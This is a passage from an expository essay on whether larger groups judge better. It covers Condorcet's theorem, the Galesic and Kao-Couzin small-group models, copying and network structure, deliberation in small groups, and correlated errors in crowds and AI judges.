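She accepts that majority voting amplifies prejudices that most voters share, but thinks a society that encourages dissent is unlikely to combine large errors with little diversity. She also notes that the number of considerations people use may grow much more slowly than the number of voters. Millions of people may judge candidates on little besides the economy, social policy, foreign policy and charisma. A fairly small random sample might then contain most of the available variety, as with the twelve step sizes.

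Romaniega objects that the argument assumes ability while claiming to show that diversity matters more. In Hong and Page's model, nobody makes a solution worse, so adding a member can do no harm. Romaniega builds a rival model in which members can disagree and block progress, and in it a more able but less diverse group does better. He regards neither model as evidence about real politics. His objection still shows that Landemore needs a separate reason to think discussion filters out bad contributions.

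### What has to be true

Larger groups judge better only if there is a correct answer, or at least a better one, that does not depend on what the group decides. Members must also be more likely to choose it than any particular wrong answer. When they estimate a quantity, their errors must fall on both sides of the truth. Their mistakes must differ enough from person to person that adding people cancels them out.

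Adding members improves a group's judgement only if they are nearly as good as the existing ones. Suppose one expert is right 90% of the time and two people who are right 60% of the time join her. A majority of the three is right only 79% of the time. If the newcomers are right 80% of the time, the majority is right 93% of the time. They must be right more than 75% of the time for the majority to do better than the expert alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this problem does not arise when organisers draw an entirely new, larger group at random instead of adding weaker members to a strong one, because the larger group is then no less able on average.

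Adding people helps a group solve a problem only if they bring approaches the group lacks and the group can recognise a better solution. Hong and Page assume that problem-solvers always know which of two solutions is better. In Girotra's experiment, the students mostly did not know which of their own ideas were better, and their rankings correlated with the judges' at less than 0.2.

Finally, people must judge about as well in a large group as in a small one. If members become less informed or make less effort as the group grows, p falls. A group of 11 with p = 0.6 is right 75% of the time, while a group of 101 in which p has fallen to 0.51 is right only 58% of the time.

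## The case that growth in numbers lowers quality

By Condorcet's reasoning, a country that wants accurate verdicts should have juries of several hundred people. In practice, juries and other committees are much smaller. Mirta Galesic, who studies how groups make decisions, gives typical sizes in her lecture slides *Social learning strategies Collective problem solving* (2017):

| Body | Members |
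|---|---|
| Juries in most countries | 6 to 15 |
| Central bank boards | 5 to 12 |
| Subcommittees of the US Congress | 10 to 15 |
| Town councils in Britain and Australia | 5 to 30 |
| Parliamentary committees in the US, the EU and Australia | 20 to 40 |

Committees may be small simply because large meetings cost more and take longer. Some researchers argue that small groups can also judge better, even if additional members cost nothing and are as able as the existing ones. Others argue that fast growth makes a field less original because most newcomers copy existing work.

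### Easy questions and hard ones

In Condorcet's theorem, voters have the same chance of being right on every question. Real experts usually do better than chance, but on some questions most of them are wrong. Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos (2015), in *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, worked out how group size affects accuracy when a committee faces some questions that most experts get right and others that most get wrong.

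Suppose 70% of a committee's questions are easy, so that each member has a 0.8 chance of being right, and 30% are hard, so that each has a 0.4 chance. The committee cannot tell in advance which kind comes next. One person is right with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68. Majority votes give these results:

| Members | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
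| 3 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| 25 | almost 1 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 101 | almost 1 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Very large | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

A group of nine gets 98% of the easy questions right, so a larger group can gain at most two percentage points on those. On the hard questions, a group of nine is right 27% of the time, and a very large group loses all 27 points. The Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic works, explains that a small group is a noisier sample of expert opinion. If only 40% of experts know the answer, a random committee of nine may happen to include a majority of five who know it, but a committee of 101 will almost never include 51.

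The peak comes at nine members because adding two more loses more on hard questions than it gains on easy ones. Two new members can change a majority decision only if the existing members are split by a single vote. As a group grows, votes this close become rarer, and they do so faster on easy questions than on hard ones. When a group grows from one member to three, the gain on easy questions is 4.7 times the loss on hard ones. Each further pair of members cuts this ratio by a third, to 3.1, 2.1 and 1.4, and then to 0.9 when the group grows from nine to eleven.

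Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, turned this reasoning into a formula. If e is the share of easy questions, p₁ is each member's accuracy on them and p₂ is each member's accuracy on hard ones, then, provided that a moderate size is best at all:

best size ≈ 2 × ln[(e / (1 − e)) × (2p₁ − 1) / (1 − 2p₂)] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

For the committee above, this comes to 9.6, and the nearest odd number is 9. The exact size matters little, since any odd-sized committee with 5 to 25 members is right 75% to 77% of the time.

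Chen and colleagues studied AI systems that ask a language model the same question many times and take the most common answer. They tested GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, on 500 fact-checking questions. As the number of answers per question increased from 2 to 1,000, accuracy rose and then fell. On one hard question, the model gave the right answer 34% of the time and a particular wrong answer 56% of the time, so collecting more answers made the wrong one more likely to win. The experiment shows that accuracy can rise and then fall on a real set of questions. It is weaker evidence about committees, because one model's repeated answers are independent of each other, whereas human experts influence each other.

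### When a moderate size is best

Galesic and colleagues give two conditions for their result. Experts' accuracy must exceed one half on easy questions by more than it falls short of one half on hard ones, and easy questions must be more common. The committee above meets both conditions. Accuracy is 0.8 on easy questions (0.3 above one half) and 0.4 on hard ones (0.1 below), and 70% of the questions are easy.

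The first condition guarantees that a very large group is never the best choice. But even together, the two conditions do not guarantee that a group beats one person. Suppose 60% of questions are easy, and each expert answers 99% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones correctly. One expert is right 67% of the time and three experts 64%, because the group can gain almost nothing on the easy questions.

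With other figures, the largest possible group does best. If each person is right on 60% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones, and 70% of the questions are easy, one person is right 45% of the time and a very large group is right 70% of the time.

Galesic therefore looked for real accuracy figures, and found that experts in four fields meet the first condition. The table shows her figures and the best committee size, according to the formula, if 70% or 90% of questions are easy.

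| Field | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions | Best size, 70% easy | Best size, 90% easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 0.88 | 0.34 | 5 | 9 |
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.41 | 9 | 15 |
| Economics | 0.86 | 0.43 | 7 | 11 |
| General knowledge | 0.86 | 0.38 | 5 | 9 |

Galesic concludes that a team of five to nine can do as well as or better than a larger one if surprising mistakes are possible. The calculation supports this when 70% of questions are easy, but the best size is larger when hard questions are rarer.

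A more serious problem is that each field's figures are averages, which don't show how accuracy varies among the easy questions or among the hard ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a condition called Tendency to Competence, under which larger groups still do better. It requires accuracy to exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. For example, at least as many questions must have an accuracy of 0.6 as have 0.4, and at least as many must have 0.7 as have 0.3.

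The committee in the worked example fails this condition because its members have an accuracy of 0.4 on many questions and 0.6 on none. Suppose instead that each member's accuracy is 0.8 on 40% of the questions, 0.6 on 30% and 0.4 on the remaining 30%. As the group grows, its gains on the 0.6 questions exactly cancel its losses on the 0.4 questions. Its gains on the 0.8 questions therefore raise its overall accuracy from 62% for one person towards 70%, without a fall at any size.

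The averages for this mixture still meet both of Galesic's conditions. Easy questions make up 70% of the total, and average accuracy on them is 0.71, which is further above one half than 0.4 is below it. Two averages per field therefore cannot show whether a moderately sized committee is best. That requires knowing how many questions there are at each level of difficulty.

The argument also covers only votes between options. Galesic accepts that when a diverse group averages numerical estimates, more people reduce the error. She does not apply the argument to national elections and referendums, because voters often want different things and no option is simply correct. Even where the argument applies, having many experts available does no harm, because an organisation with 1,000 equally able experts can draw nine at random for each vote.

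### When members rely on the same information

Large groups can also do badly because their members rely on the same source of information. In *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, Kao and Couzin (2014) model animals that use two cues to choose between two options, such as two places to feed. One cue might be a landmark that looks the same to every animal, so all who rely on it are right or wrong together. The other might be a faint smell that each animal samples separately, so the animals' errors are independent.

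Each member uses the independent cue with probability p and the shared cue otherwise, then votes for the option that cue favours. The group adopts the majority's choice. The independent cue is right with probability r and the shared cue with probability s, and both are more accurate than guessing.

In a very large group, a share p × r of the members vote correctly because of the independent cue. If the shared cue is wrong, theirs are the only correct votes, so the majority is right only if p × r is more than one half. That gives the condition:

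p > 1 / (2r)

If the shared cue is right, only members misled by the independent cue vote wrongly. Their share is p × (1 − r), which is always below one half. A very large group that meets the condition is therefore right whether or not the shared cue is right, and its accuracy approaches 1. A very large group that does not meet it is right only when the shared cue is right, so its accuracy approaches s.

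Suppose three quarters of the members use the independent cue (p = 0.75) and it is right 60% of the time (r = 0.6). The condition requires p to be above 0.83, so this group doesn't meet it. Out of 1,000 members, 750 use the independent cue, of whom about 450 vote correctly and 300 wrongly. The other 250 follow the shared cue. If the shared cue is right, the correct option wins by 700 votes to 300. If it is wrong, the correct option loses by 450 to 550. The quarter of members who follow the shared cue therefore decide every vote, even though the other three quarters would have chosen correctly by 450 to 300.

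A small group can escape this because chance changes the proportions. If the shared cue is also right 60% of the time, groups of different sizes have these chances of choosing correctly:

| Members | Chance of a correct decision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.66 |
| 21 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.66 |
| 1,001 | 0.60 |

When the shared cue is wrong, a group of 21 still chooses correctly 32% of the time, because unusually many members may happen to use the independent cue, or to be right when they use it. When the shared cue is right, the group chooses wrongly by chance only 3% of the time. A group of 1,001 makes almost none of those errors, but it also almost never chooses correctly when the shared cue is wrong.

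The arithmetic is the same as in Galesic's model. Each member votes correctly with probability 0.70 when the shared cue is correct, which makes the question easy, and with probability 0.45 when the cue is wrong, which makes it hard.

As in Galesic's model, a small change in the figures can reverse the result. If 85% of members use the independent cue instead of 75%, p × r rises from 0.45 to 0.51 and the accuracy of very large groups approaches 1. Kao and Couzin calculated how often their condition holds if every combination of reliabilities is equally likely. It holds in 50% of cases if animals always use the more reliable cue, in 18% if they use each cue in proportion to its reliability, and never if they pick a cue at random. These percentages describe the model and can't be used to infer how often real groups meet the condition.

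Kao and Couzin also modelled a single cue whose reliability rises and falls for everyone at once, as when a current disturbs a smell in the water. Large groups again often failed to reach perfect accuracy, but the best group size was usually either one or as many as possible, rather than a moderate number.

Both models assume that members' behaviour stays fixed, even when it repeatedly leads to wrong decisions. In the example, a very large group would almost always be right if everyone switched to the independent cue. Kao, Miller and colleagues (2014) found that animals learning as part of a group adjust their use of cues as the group's size changes, without needing to know that size. Their accuracy comes very close to the best possible. But this learning requires feedback. Fish soon find out whether a place has food, while jurors may never find out whether they convicted the right person.

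A large group can also let a few members decide, as many schools of fish do. Couzin says in Princeton University's *Too many chefs* (2014) that the number of decision-makers matters, but that the size of the whole group may not.

There is little direct evidence from people. Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas (2024) planned an online experiment in which one person or three people together made decisions using signals that were sometimes correlated. The resulting article, *Too Good to Be True*, reports that participants did poorly and that groups were about as accurate as individuals. Groups of three are too small to test the prediction that accuracy falls in large groups. Kao and Couzin's model, with the figures in the table above, predicts only a four-point advantage for three people over one.

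### Imitators and inventors

Fast growth can also increase copying in a field. *Dilution of expertise in the rise and fall of collective innovation* (Durán Nebreda, O'Brien and colleagues, 2022) models a field that becomes popular so quickly that newcomers outnumber the available experts. Experts can invent, but most newcomers copy what they find, and later newcomers copy the copies. Diversity, defined as the fraction of products that are unique, then falls.

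Dilution can happen without any loss of ideas. Suppose 100 inventors each release one original game a year, and 100 imitators each release one copy. Half of all new games are original. If the number of imitators rises to 900, only a tenth are original, although there are still 100 original games. People who can recognise the originals are no worse off, but anyone who picks at random is much less likely to get one.

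Durán Nebreda and colleagues compared their model with early personal computers and home consoles, social media posts and cryptocurrencies. They report that each case departed fairly abruptly from standard models of how products spread, while the number of imitators was growing exponentially. Their own model reproduces the changes in diversity and the boom-and-bust cycle.

In an article for The Conversation, the team describes its evidence, which covers Atari games from 1979 to 1991, posts on the discussion site Reddit from 2018 to 2019, and the technical documents that accompanied new cryptocurrencies from 2015 to 2020. The researchers treated each product as a text, made of English words or computer code. They measured how repetitive each text was and how much it differed from earlier ones, much as plagiarism-detection software does.

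In all three cases, originality declined before the number of new products collapsed. Atari's output grew exponentially between 1980 and 1983, while the games' code became simpler and more repetitive. Programmers were copying successful games such as *Space Invaders* and *Centipede*. The market crashed in 1983. The researchers think measures like theirs might give warning of such a collapse.

All four members of this team later helped to write *Is disruption decreasing, or is it accelerating?* (Bentley, Borycz and colleagues, 2023), which weakens part of the evidence by pointing out that the share of unique words falls in any body of text that grows exponentially. Most words on the first page of a book are new, but by page 1,000 nearly all of them have appeared earlier in the book. Growth alone can therefore lower the share of unique material, even if the contributors are as inventive as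 before.

This objection applies mainly to comparisons between a product and earlier ones. It does not explain why the code within individual Atari games became more repetitive, and that repetition supports the claim that people were copying. It is harder to show that copying caused the collapses. The researchers chose three cases that all ended in collapse. Without comparing them to fields that grew just as fast and did not collapse, they cannot tell how often originality falls in a booming field that goes on to thrive.

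*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) directly varied the size of teams of AI agents in which one agent was the expert. Larger teams fell further below the expert's performance in all three tasks, even when the agents knew which one was the expert. The paper calls this "expertise dilution" too, but it is a process loss, because the teams failed to use knowledge that one member already had. The complaint in the boom-and-bust cases is instead that too few newcomers had anything original to contribute.

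The effect of growth on originality therefore depends on what newcomers can do. In Kremer's model, every person has the same chance of inventing something, so the number of inventors grows as fast as the population. Dilution occurs only if the number of experts grows more slowly than the number of participants. That is plausible in a three-year boom, since few newcomers have time to become experts. Over several decades, people who began by copying can learn to invent, and the number of experts may catch up.

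## The case that organisation matters more than number

What newcomers can contribute also depends on how the group works. Torrance's air crews were more likely to fail to use a correct answer when it came from the gunner than when it came from the pilot. Researchers who think organisation matters more than number regard this as typical. They think size and ability set a group's potential, and organisation determines how much of it the group achieves. The clearest tests of this view keep the number of people fixed and change only who can communicate with whom, or when.

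### Searching and copying

People working on the same problem can search for new solutions or copy good ones that others have found. A group needs both, because searching produces discoveries and copying spreads them. In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman published a computer model in which fast communication leads to too much copying.

Each simulated problem-solver has a solution, which is a string of digits with a score. In every round, they look at their contacts' solutions and copy the best one if it beats their own. Otherwise they change one digit and keep the change if it raises the score. The problem has many dead ends, meaning solutions that changing one digit can't improve even though better ones exist.

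If everyone can see everyone else, a good solution can reach the whole group in one round. The average score rises quickly, but soon everyone is working on the same solution and gets stuck when they can't improve it further. In a ring of 100 people who see only the two beside them, that solution would take 50 rounds to reach the far side. Meanwhile, others keep improving different solutions, and one of these may prove better. In the long run, Lazer and Friedman's slow network scored higher than the fully connected one.

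Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found the opposite in an experiment with real people, published in 2012. Groups of 16, each connected in one of eight networks, searched for high-scoring solutions, and the groups whose networks spread information faster did better. People in the faster networks also explored more, whereas Lazer and Friedman's model implies that they would explore less.

Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, reproduced both results by changing the rule for copying. They simulated 100 problem-solvers in ten networks, including Mason and Watts's eight. Slow networks did better when each problem-solver looked at three contacts and considered the best solution among them, while fast networks did better when each considered the most common solution. In both cases, problem-solvers switched only if the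 new solution was better than their own. Few solutions are common early in the search, so problem-solvers who follow the majority spend longer searching on their own, and a fast network then helps to spread what they find.

Mason and Watts's players were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that at least two of their three contacts shared, which fits this explanation. But Barkoczi and Galesic do not know exactly which rules those players followed, and in their own simulations every member of a group follows the same rule.

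*Impact of network structure on collective learning* describes a data science competition in which slow networks beat fast ones in every trial. The simulations predict this if contestants mostly copied whoever had the best result.

Contacts can also work together on something new. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) adds such collaboration to a similar model and finds that groups that only copy often do worse than the same number of people working independently. When members mainly collaborate, highly connected networks do best. In one version, members collaborate for some of ten rounds and copy in the rest. If they collaborate for even the first round, a fully connected network beats a chain on both its best solution and its average. Whether more connections help therefore depends on whether people use them to copy or to collaborate.

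### Keeping different building blocks

Many inventions combine earlier ones, so a group that settles on one approach may lose the parts it needs later. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, studied this with a computer game for 300 students at Arizona State University. Players started with six resources and combined up to four at a time. A successful combination produced a new item, such as a tool, that they could combine further. They needed at least eight discoveries to build a totem pole, and more complex totems scored higher.

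Some students played alone for the full 45 minutes. Others played in groups and could see what the other members had discovered and how to make it. One set of six-player groups consisted of smaller, partly separate subgroups.

| Arrangement | Players who built a totem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 18% | 181 |
| Group of three | 70% | 774 |
| Group of six, fully connected | 87% | 1,461 |
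| Group of six, partly connected | 100% | 1,275 |

The best of the 60 people who played alone scored 1,250. Nobody in a group of three beat that, but 70% of players in the fully connected groups of six reached it, as did 90% in the partly connected groups of six. The partly connected groups did not have a higher average score than the fully connected ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. But their scores varied less, with a standard deviation of 162 points instead of 1,599.

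Derex and Boyd think the subgroups explored more thoroughly. Six resources allow 209 combinations, and four new items raise the number to 1,000. Once a group adds a discovery to its stock, useful combinations of the older items become harder to find among the new possibilities. Subgroups that have not heard of the discovery keep searching the smaller set.

Derex and Boyd's *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016) reports a second experiment, which produced a much larger difference. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students in Montpellier tried to make a remedy for an imaginary virus from six ingredients, and the most effective remedies required two separate intermediate discoveries. All the students were in groups of six. Some groups worked as a single unit throughout, while others, according to *Collective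 minds*, worked as three pairs that exchanged members twice. ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016) reports that nobody in the fully connected groups found the most complex remedies, compared with 58% of people in the partly connected groups.

Separating a group into smaller teams can help so much because the teams may make different discoveries. Suppose two routes, A and B, each lead to one of two necessary discoveries, and a team that has started on one route ignores the other. Six people who share everything follow the same route and never have both discoveries. If they form three separate pairs, each equally likely to take either route, the chance that all three take the same one is 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. In the other 75% of cases, the group as a whole has both discoveries, and someone who changes pairs can bring them together.

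The virus game required players to combine the results of two routes, so it is weak evidence about problems that one line of work can solve. Separation also hurts a group that needs depth more than variety. In the model in *Cultural selection shapes network structure* (Smolla and Akçay, 2019), people in dense networks have fewer skills than people in sparse ones but are better at those they have, because they keep meeting others who practise the same skills.

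Too much separation can also prevent useful combinations. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, conclude that culture accumulates best at intermediate levels of fragmentation. Czaplicka, Baumann and Rahwan (2025), in *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, find a similar pattern in a simulated population of 100. As people gain more contacts, the number of different inventions falls steadily, but the average benefit per person rises and then declines.

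### Averaging the answers of small groups

Subgroups can also improve numerical estimates. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with an audience of 5,180 people at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires in 2015. Each person first answered eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

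The main comparison uses the 280 groups (1,400 people) with complete answers. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 people's first answers, but one or two group answers were no better than the average of five or ten separate individuals. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 100 students in a laboratory. The average of four of their group answers was more accurate than the average of all 5,180 first answers from the auditorium.

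The mean estimate of four groups can be more accurate than that of a crowd of any size if discussion reduces an error that most of the crowd shares. Suppose individuals overestimate a weight by 12 kg on average, with a standard deviation of 40 kg. The typical error of the mean of N people is √(12² + 40²/N), which is 12.05 kg for 1,400 people and cannot fall below 12 kg. If groups overestimate by 4 kg on average, with a standard deviation of 20 kg, the typical error of the mean of four groups is √(4² + 20²/4), or 10.8 kg.

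Navajas and colleagues found that the groups' answers were less biased than the average of their members' first answers. Answers within each group also moved closer together, while the averages of different groups moved further apart. Averaging final answers from people who were each in a different group therefore produced 26% less error than averaging the answers of whole groups. Other experiments have shown that social influence can make a crowd less accurate, but here it acted only within groups of five, so it could not lead the whole auditorium to the same mistake.

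A second attempt without discussion reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%, so extra time to think does not explain the improvement. The groups also did better than any of seven simple rules for combining their members' first answers, such as taking the median or following the most confident person. When asked how they had reached agreement, the laboratory participants gave the highest rating to sharing arguments and reasoning together.

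In *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, Stafford finds the result compelling but would like another research team to replicate it, and notes that the live format gives limited insight into what the groups did. A follow-up, *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026), gives that insight, though two of the original researchers worked on it. In the first of its three studies, 500 people in groups of four discussed similar questions in online chatrooms. The groups' answers had 39% less error than the averages of their members' first answers.

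In the chat records, groups reached agreement in two ways. Some shared their first guesses and combined them. Others ignored the guesses and split the question into easier parts, a method associated with the physicist Enrico Fermi. To estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower, for example, they might compare it to a 100-storey building, allow 3.5 metres per storey and arrive at 350 metres, which is 26 metres too high. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues call this collective Fermi estimation. Groups that relied on it more tended to have smaller errors, but the correlation was only −0.20.

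To test whether breaking questions down itself improved accuracy, the researchers told 30 groups to do this and another 30 to combine their guesses. The first set of groups did better, but the difference was small (0.26 standard deviations), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.61. In the third study, all 160 participants broke questions down, half of them alone and half in groups of four. Those in groups improved more on the questions they worked through, perhaps because members corrected one another's assumptions. Their conversations contained more remarks that a figure was too high or too low.

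Every group in these studies had four or five members, so the results do not show whether groups of ten would reason better or worse. The studies also used numerical questions with known answers, and Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method helps with choices between options.

### A general factor of group performance

If organisation matters as much as its advocates think, a group that works well together should do well at many tasks. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists summarise as a general factor of intelligence. In 2010 the organisational psychologist Anita Woolley and her colleagues reported a similar factor for groups. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks that included puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. A single factor accounted for about 43% of the variation in the groups'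 scores.

This factor, called collective intelligence, was only weakly related to the average intelligence of a group's members. It was higher in groups whose members shared speaking turns more equally and were better at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes.

Other researchers dispute how strong the factor is and where it comes from. In 2017, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from several such studies and argued that scores on different tasks were too weakly correlated to support a general factor. They also showed that a few groups making little effort on any task could make such a factor appear to exist. In the same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported that members' individual IQs explained most of the differences between groups.

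Woolley's team replied in 2021 with an analysis of 22 studies covering 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and the way members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. The original result is therefore unlikely to have been a fluke. But a correlation with equal turn-taking doesn't show that making people take equal turns would improve a group, because able members may just have more to say to each other.

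### The reply from number

Those who stress number can accept nearly all of this evidence and still reply that organisation is easier to vary in a larger group. Nine people, for example, cannot form a hundred separate teams.

In the example with two routes, suppose route B is harder to notice, so that each pair has only a 10% chance of taking it. The chance that both routes are covered is then 27% with three pairs and 88% with twenty. Good organisation stops the pairs from copying each other too early, but only more pairs can make it likely that one of them takes route B.

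The totem experiment also fits this reply. Increasing the number of players from three to six, with everyone connected, nearly doubled the average score, while dividing the six into subgroups did not raise it. In Czaplicka and colleagues' model, the average benefit in a fully connected population keeps rising as the population grows, but only in proportion to the logarithm of population size.

Splitting a population can also greatly reduce how much it invents. Creanza, Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, simulate a population of 50 people who invent tools and combine them into new ones. The population ends up with about 40,000 tools, compared with about 8,000 if the same people live in two groups with no contact. The size of this gap depends on the assumption that every combination of two major inventions is useful. The model also leaves out the main danger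 of close contact in Lazer and Friedman's model, because people who learn of an invention keep looking for others.

There is less evidence from larger working teams. *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* reports on 47 teams of 1 to 32 people who mapped the effects of a disaster from incoming messages. People in teams made less effort than people working alone, but they collaborated more as the teams grew. The largest teams outperformed the same number of independent workers.

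A large group can still fail to use this advantage. Twenty students discussing in four groups gave a more accurate answer than an auditorium of 5,180 people who had not yet spoken to each other. But the auditorium had enough people for hundreds of separate discussions, and when Navajas and colleagues averaged the final answers from different groups, each increase in the number of groups reduced the error further.

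## Do errors cancel as a crowd grows?

Quadrupling a crowd halves the error of its average only if people's errors are independent. People who read the same news and learned the same methods tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less.

### How many independent judges a crowd is worth

Suppose every judge's error has the same variance, σ², and the errors of any two judges correlate at ρ (rho). The sum of N errors then has N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the total by N² gives the variance of the crowd's average error:

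σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

The average of n independent judges would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the number of independent judges that would be just as accurate as the crowd:

equivalent number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, credit this use of the formula to Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler, who published it in 1985. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Leslie Kish's 1965 work. As N grows, the equivalent number approaches 1/ρ.

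| Judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Ceiling | none | 20 | 5 | 2 |

With ρ = 0.2, a hundred judges are worth about 4.8 independent ones, and no crowd is worth more than 5. Ten judges with ρ = 0.1 are worth 5.3, more than a crowd of any size with ρ = 0.2.

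When judges tend to make the same errors, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI models as judges on 1,000 items. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine together provided only as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, that number would have been below one on average.

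### Random error and shared bias

Some shared errors change direction from one question to the next. Economists who all miss a recession forecast too much growth that year, and they may all forecast too little the next. Errors like these produce the correlation ρ. Others always go the same way, as when people habitually guess too low. If b is the size of this constant bias, the expected squared error of the crowd's average is:

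b² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / N

Only the last term depends on the number of people. Suppose b is 10 kg, σ is 40 kg and ρ is 0.2. The typical error is 41 kg for one person, 23.4 kg for ten people and 20.8 kg for a hundred. It cannot fall below 20.5 kg.

Constant bias can be large. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich six questions about Swiss geography and crime. The ordinary mean of their first guesses was too high on every question, by between 59% and 1,357%, because a few guesses were enormous. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and so gives extreme ones less weight, was too low on every question, by 12% to 55%. For example, Switzerland's population density was 184 people per square kilometre, but the ordinary mean of the guesses was 2,644 and the geometric mean was 132.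 Asking more students of the same kind would have made both means more stable but no closer to 184.

A prediction market can avoid some of this, because anyone who spots a mistaken price can profit by trading against it. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that traders on the American exchange Kalshi were mostly young men, yet its prices predicted the national race better than every poll-based forecaster. One of these, FiveThirtyEight, beat Kalshi only in House districts where few people traded. But markets have biases too. According to *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), political prices on Kalshi and its rival Polymarket are often too close to 50%. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) finds that online markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals, and explains that such a bias can survive if few informed traders bet against it.

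### How accuracy rises with crowd size

In 1978 the psychologist Robin Hogarth worked out how many experts are worth consulting and concluded that 8 to 12 are usually enough. He measured accuracy by validity, the correlation between estimates and the true values. If r is the average correlation between the judges' estimates, then:

validity of the average = average individual validity × √(N / (1 + (N − 1)r))

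The average of ten judges has 90% of the validity of an unlimited number's average when r = 0.3, and 97% when r = 0.6. Broomell and Budescu report a mean correlation of 0.60 among 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast its page sales, and correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These are correlations between judges' estimates, not between their errors (ρ). Good judges agree partly because they are all close to the truth, so r can be high even when ρ is low.

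Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, measured how forecast errors fall as the number of forecasters rises. They used the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2023, which in recent decades has had about 40 participants at a time. For each quarter and each group size from 1 to 20, they drew 30,000 random groups and averaged the members' forecasts. The squared error of the average forecast levelled off at about 80% of a single forecaster's for economic growth and about 60% for inflation. They conclude that 5 to 10 forecasters provide most of the benefit.

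By the formula above, those levels imply a ρ of about 0.8 for growth and 0.6 for inflation (counting any constant bias as part of the shared error). The average of any number of such forecasts would be no more accurate than the average of 1.25 independent ones for growth, or 1.7 for inflation.

In the formula, N people always remove 1 − 1/N of the squared error that an unlimited crowd would remove, so ten people remove 90% of it whatever ρ is. The finding that most of the benefit comes from the first ten people is therefore less informative than how much error is left. If errors are independent, ten people leave 10% of one person's squared error and a hundred leave 1%, so the extra ninety remove nine tenths of what remained. For the growth forecasts, ten people leave 82% and a hundred would leave 80.2%, so the extra ninety would remove about a fiftieth of what remained.

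Evidence from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast world events, suggests that larger crowds can still help. Analysts grade its probability forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). According to Rethink Priorities' *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?*, doubling the number of forecasters lowers the score by about 0.012, but a forecast from ten people is nearly as reliable as one from thirty. This comparison could mislead if easy questions attract more forecasters.

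A later analysis, *More Is Probably More* (nikos, 2023), avoided that problem by drawing random groups of different sizes from the forecasters on the same question, using questions with at least 150 forecasters. Average scores kept improving beyond a hundred forecasters, though the gains shrank. The variation in scores between random groups fell sharply at first and changed little after about thirty people. These results probably overstate the effect of size, because a small group is more likely to miss the latest forecasts, which tend to be better. People who join after a publicity drive may also be less skilled than the existing forecasters.

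*Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* (Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues, 2019) covers the widest range of questions. It reports about 510,000 answers from 1,707 people to 1,000 questions on 50 topics, from the age of celebrities to the species of trees. The study did not vary the size of the crowd, but each question had more than a hundred answers in each condition. On single questions, the crowd ranked on average at the 66th percentile of its members when the answer was a number and at the 60th when people chose between options. Over a topic of 20 questions, it ranked at about the 86th percentile. Individuals who beat the crowd on one question often did badly on the next, while the crowd was consistently fairly good. Someone who needs many answers on a subject therefore gains more from a crowd than the single-question results suggest.

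### When people see one another's estimates

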